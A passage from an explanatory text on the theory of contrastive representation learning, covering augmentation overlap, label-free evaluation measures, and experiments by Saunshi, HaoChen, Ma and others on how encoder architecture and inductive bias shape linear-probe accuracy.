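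For trained encoders, the bound is too loose to be useful. The adjusted contrastive loss cannot fall below −1, and a classifier that gives every class equal probability has an adjusted loss of 0, so the bound guarantees better performance than guessing only if Dε is below 0.5. The SimCLR encoder with an alignment loss of 0.47 has a root-mean-square distance of about 0.69 between positive pairs. Since ε has to cover the worst pair, it is at least that large, and Dε exceeds 0.5 even when D = 1. The theorem shows how overlap could produce classes, but it does not explain that encoder's accuracy.

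### When the crops are too small

Stronger augmentation adds edges, which at first mostly join images of the same class. Eventually the crops become so small that a patch of brown fur could come from a cat or a dog. Alignment then pulls the two classes together, as it did the two cars. If there are enough such patches, a chain of edges connects the whole dataset and perfect alignment means collapse, as it did when augmentation rotated angles on a circle by up to 20°.

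Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with two classes at opposite ends of an ordinary sphere, where augmentation adds random noise to each point. As the noise grew, accuracy rose and then fell to 50%. Accuracy was highest when each class was closely connected and no edge joined the two.

They also trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with different crop sizes. To draw a graph, they made 20 views of each image in a sample and linked two images if their closest views had nearly the same features in a pretrained network:

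| Share of the image kept by a crop | Accuracy | Links between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25% | Few, most images isolated |
| 8–100% | 75% | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29% | 87.6% between classes |

With ten equal classes, 90% of random links would be between classes, so the links in the last row are almost unrelated to class. But these links are based on similarity measured by a trained network, while the theorem requires two images to share an identical view. So the table is good evidence that crop size matters, but weaker evidence that shared views are the reason.

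Their analysis of random graphs also suggests why plain noise makes a poor augmentation. In high dimensions, points are far apart, so it takes a lot of noise to connect the images in a class, and that much noise can make them unrecognisable. Crops and colour shifts can make two cars look alike while leaving each recognisable as a car.

### A measure of overlap without labels

Zhang and colleagues developed a measure of overlap that needs no labels, called the confusion ratio, C. It is the share of views for which the nearest view of any other image is at least as close as the farthest view of the same image.

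Confusion keeps rising with stronger augmentation even after accuracy has started to fall, so on its own it is a poor guide. They therefore compare the encoder before and after training:

$$\mathrm{ARC}=\frac{1-C_{\mathrm{final}}}{1-C_{\mathrm{initial}}}$$

If weak augmentation gives an initial confusion of 0.1 and training removes all of it, the score is 1.1. If strong augmentation gives 0.9 and training lowers it to 0.5, the score is 5. If the augmentation is so strong that confusion stays at 0.99 throughout training, the score is 1.

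A few odd crops can distort the maximum and minimum distances, so versions that use means or medians were also tested. Across CIFAR-10 encoders trained with different augmentations, the improved measure had a correlation of 0.954 with linear-probe accuracy. An earlier label-free measure, the accuracy of predicting how far an image had been rotated, had a correlation of 0.905. The InfoNCE loss predicted accuracy poorly, mostly staying between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. On ImageNet, the original measure also tracked accuracy closely.

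Zhang and colleagues compared six versions of the measure in the same settings where they then tested it against its rivals, which somewhat favours the measure. The encoders differed mainly in their augmentations, so the correlation shows that the measure can help to choose a crop size, but not that it can help to choose an architecture. If images share no views, the measure gives a scrambled encoder the same score as the original, because scrambling moves all views of an image together and preserves every distance that the measure uses.

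### Naming the source among 5,000 images

Saunshi and colleagues directly tested how much real augmentations overlap. They gave a ResNet-18 5,000 outputs, one for each training image in a single CIFAR-10 class, and trained it to identify which image a view came from. If different images often produced the same view, no classifier could do this reliably. On new augmentations of the same images, the network's accuracy averaged more than 99.5% across the ten classes, both with SimCLR's full set of augmentations and with weaker sets.

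The cars and pens show what such accuracy implies. Let p be the share of an object's views that show the wheel or nib. The best possible guesser is wrong about half of those views. The table also gives $\lambda_3$, which measures how well each class holds together, and the rise in the alignment loss when b and d swap places:

| p | Best accuracy at naming the object | $\lambda_3$ | Rise in alignment loss |
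|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version of the pattern in the third column. If the lowest possible error rate in identifying the source image is δ, then among N equally likely images $\lambda_{m+1}$ is at most 2δ/(1 − m/N). For δ = 0.005, N = 5,000 and m = 128, that is 0.0103. The spectral bound divides the excess loss by the square of a number no larger than this. With m′ = 10, an excess of only 0.0001 makes the second term about 9.5 before constants, while an error rate can be at most 1.

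To connect a class, the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues requires only a path between images, so views that turn up once in a thousand draws could be enough. But the theorem also requires every positive pair to be close, including the rare ones, and training minimises an average that barely depends on rare pairs. For example, suppose p = 0.01 and τ = 0.5, with the four objects at the corners of a square and the wheel and nib with A and C. The order car, car, pen, pen then has a limiting loss only 0.02 lower than the order in which cars and pens alternate. Overlap does break the tie, but other imperfections in a trained encoder could easily outweigh such a small difference.

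A better reply is that HaoChen and colleagues define their graph over the population of all images, so their assumption is about that population. The 5,000 trucks are a tiny sample of all possible trucks. Two of them may share no view but still be connected through thousands of uncollected photographs, and the 5,000-way test can't rule this out.

However, the encoder trains only on the images in the sample, so links through unseen photographs can affect it only if the network treats those photographs much as it treats nearby training images. HaoChen and colleagues cover this step with a standard generalisation bound, in which the number of unlabelled images needed grows with the complexity of the network class. So this defence of overlap works only if the network is limited in what it can fit, which is already a form of inductive bias.

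### Hash pixels

If the encoder's inductive bias matters, different architectures should reach different accuracies at the same contrastive loss. Saunshi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a vision transformer (ViT) and an MLP-Mixer. A ResNet slides small filters across the image. A ViT cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, and an MLP-Mixer combines patches with fully connected layers. They plotted each network's contrastive loss against its linear accuracy over the course of training, measuring both on unseen data.

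With SimCLR's full set of augmentations, the three networks had very similar accuracies at the same loss. When Saunshi and colleagues removed random cropping, and then horizontal flips as well, their accuracies at the same loss differed.

They then added "hash pixels", a few pseudorandom pixels at scattered positions. These barely change how an image looks but guarantee that no two images share a view. The ViT and the MLP-Mixer reached a much lower contrastive loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet was as accurate as before, although its loss was far from the minimum.

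The failure can't be due to poor optimisation, since the networks that failed minimised the loss best. They found a shortcut, as encoders do when they match colour histograms or rely on a pasted digit. The ResNet succeeded without any overlap, so overlap can't explain its success. The experiment doesn't show which part of the ResNet's design made it ignore the pixels.

The similar curves under full augmentation may mean that architecture hardly matters in normal use, or only that these three networks share the inductive biases that matter for CIFAR-10. The encoder that Saunshi and colleagues built by subtracting class means had poor accuracy, even though it used the same augmentations and had a low loss.

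In the 2026 comparison by Zaliaduonis and colleagues, the ResNet's lead over a fully connected network grew without cropping, which supports the same conclusion. Adding colour changes, flips and blur to cropping barely changed the fully connected network's accuracy. The networks and images were small, so the results may not hold for the large encoders now in use.

### News articles

Saunshi and colleagues found larger differences in text. They trained three encoders with m = 128 on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The simplest encoder averages an article's word vectors and ignores their order. The other two are a GRU (a recurrent network) and a transformer.

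| Augmentation | Word average | GRU | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 30% of the words | Works | Works | Fails |
| Drop 30% and shuffle the rest | Works | – | Better, but still behind |
| Keep the first or second half | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Keep either half or the full text | Works | Works | Works |

The word-averaging encoder reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, even though its contrastive loss was somewhat higher than that of the other encoders. The transformer reached a very low contrastive loss even where its accuracy was poor.

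Shuffling helped the transformer, probably because it makes word order useless for identifying an article. The word average already ignores order. An augmentation can therefore partly substitute for a restricted architecture.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the overlap theory. Adding the full text as a possible view makes two articles less likely to share a view, so it should weaken the connections within a topic. Instead, the GRU and the transformer, which had both done poorly without it, improved. Part of the gain could have come from the probe, which uses full articles, because the encoders see these in training only when the full text is a possible view. Saunshi and colleagues checked this and found that it did not account for the whole difference.

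### A guarantee for linear encoders

A theory of inductive bias has to include the set of encoders that training can choose from. Saunshi and colleagues did this for encoders of the form $f(x)=W^{\top}\phi(x)$, where φ is a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the matrix W. They kept the spectral loss but replaced the eigenvalues of the graph with those of

$$I-\Sigma(\phi)^{-1/2}\,\Sigma(\phi_{\mathcal A})\,\Sigma(\phi)^{-1/2}$$

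Here $\Sigma(\phi)$ is the features' second-moment matrix over all views, and $\Sigma(\phi_{\mathcal A})$ is the same matrix after averaging the features over each image's views. An eigenvalue is 0 for a combination of features that augmentation never changes, and close to 1 for one that varies mostly with the augmentation. The guarantee has the same form as the spectral bound, with an extra term for how well the features can predict the class from a view.

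This makes a large difference on their artificial data, which consists of lists of 50 numbers that are each 1 or −1. No two lists share a view, so the graph has $2^{50}$ separate pieces, and the spectral bound is useless unless m is around $10^{15}$.

For a linear encoder, only the eigenvalues count. The first ten coordinates, which augmentation leaves alone, have eigenvalue 0. For each of the 40 that it shrinks, the mean square of the random factor is 1/3 and the square of its mean is 1/4, so the eigenvalue is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. If the class depends on one of the first ten coordinates, the guarantee becomes

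$$\text{error}\leq 320\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}}(f)-\min_{\text{linear}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spec}}\big)$$

An excess loss of 0.0001 thus guarantees an error of at most 3.2%. The minimum is over linear encoders only, which excludes the spurious encoder that uses the signs of all 50 numbers. This explains why the linear encoder did well in the experiment despite its higher loss. But a deep network learns its features during training, so the theorem doesn't cover a ResNet.

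### Clusters that an encoder cannot split

*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) extended the idea to nonlinear encoders. The augmentation graph may contain a huge number of disconnected clusters, but an encoder of limited capacity can represent only some ways of grouping them, so training can find only those groupings.

To measure whether a function g can split a cluster S, they compare how much g differs within positive pairs and between random members of S:

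$$Q_S(g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{pos}}\left[(g(x)-g(y))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{random}}\left[(g(x)-g(x'))^2\right]}$$

If Q is 0, g divides the cluster without separating any positive pair. For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and augmentation keeps the first and multiplies the second by a random factor between 0 and 1. The graph then has four disconnected pieces, one for each combination of signs. Within the group whose first coordinate is 1, the sign of the second coordinate has Q = 0, so an unrestricted encoder can split the group this way. A linear function must use the second coordinate's value, which changes with the random factor, and this function has Q = 1/4. A linear encoder is therefore biased toward grouping by the first coordinate, which augmentation preserves.

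Their theorem assumes that the encoder can represent a division of the data into m clusters, that Q is at least β for every function it could use to split one of them further, and that a positive pair crosses between clusters with probability at most α. If every cluster lies within one class, the squared error of the best linear classifier is at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha}$$

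where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. For clusters of equal size and a small α, this is about α/β. In the overlap theory, β depends on how well the data connect each class. Here the class can be in many pieces, as long as the encoder can't tell them apart cheaply.

One of several worked cases compares a simple convolutional network with a fully connected one on inputs where a short patch determines the class but can appear anywhere. For inputs of 50 numbers and a patch of five, the convolutional network solves the task with m = 32. The fully connected network has minimisers that fail whenever m is below 800, because it can treat the same patch at different positions as different things.

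If a class consists of many disconnected pieces that lie close together, a smooth encoder, whose output changes only slowly as its input changes, has to place those pieces near each other. HaoChen and Ma note that weight decay and stochastic gradient descent tend to produce smooth encoders. This may be why weight decay added 15 points to the two-layer network's accuracy in the experiment by Saunshi and colleagues while hardly changing its loss.

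The theory covers only a relative of the spectral loss, not InfoNCE, and it requires m to equal the number of clusters. With a larger m, the encoder might fill the spare dimensions with the wrong features and leave out useful ones. Apart from the remark about smoothness, the theory also ignores the optimiser.

HaoChen and Ma also tested whether real networks are limited in this way. They trained four architectures on CIFAR-10 to keep positive pairs together while making the m output coordinates uncorrelated and equally variable. The table gives the smallest mean squared distance between positive pairs that they found on test images, on a scale that allows comparison across m. A low value means that the network can divide the data into about m groups without separating many positive pairs:

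| Groups (m) | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

As the theory requires, all four networks could form ten groups fairly cleanly but not 300. The values are only upper limits, since better training might have found a cleaner division.

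The 5,000-way test complicates this interpretation. A ResNet-18 learned to separate 5,000 images of a single class almost perfectly, so it has the capacity to form far more than 300 groups. However, it had trained on those images, while HaoChen and Ma measured their groups on images the network had not seen. A ResNet can memorise an arbitrary division of its training set, but the divisions it extends to new images seem to be much fewer and to follow the classes more closely. A theory based only on which functions the network can represent does not explain why it generalises this way.
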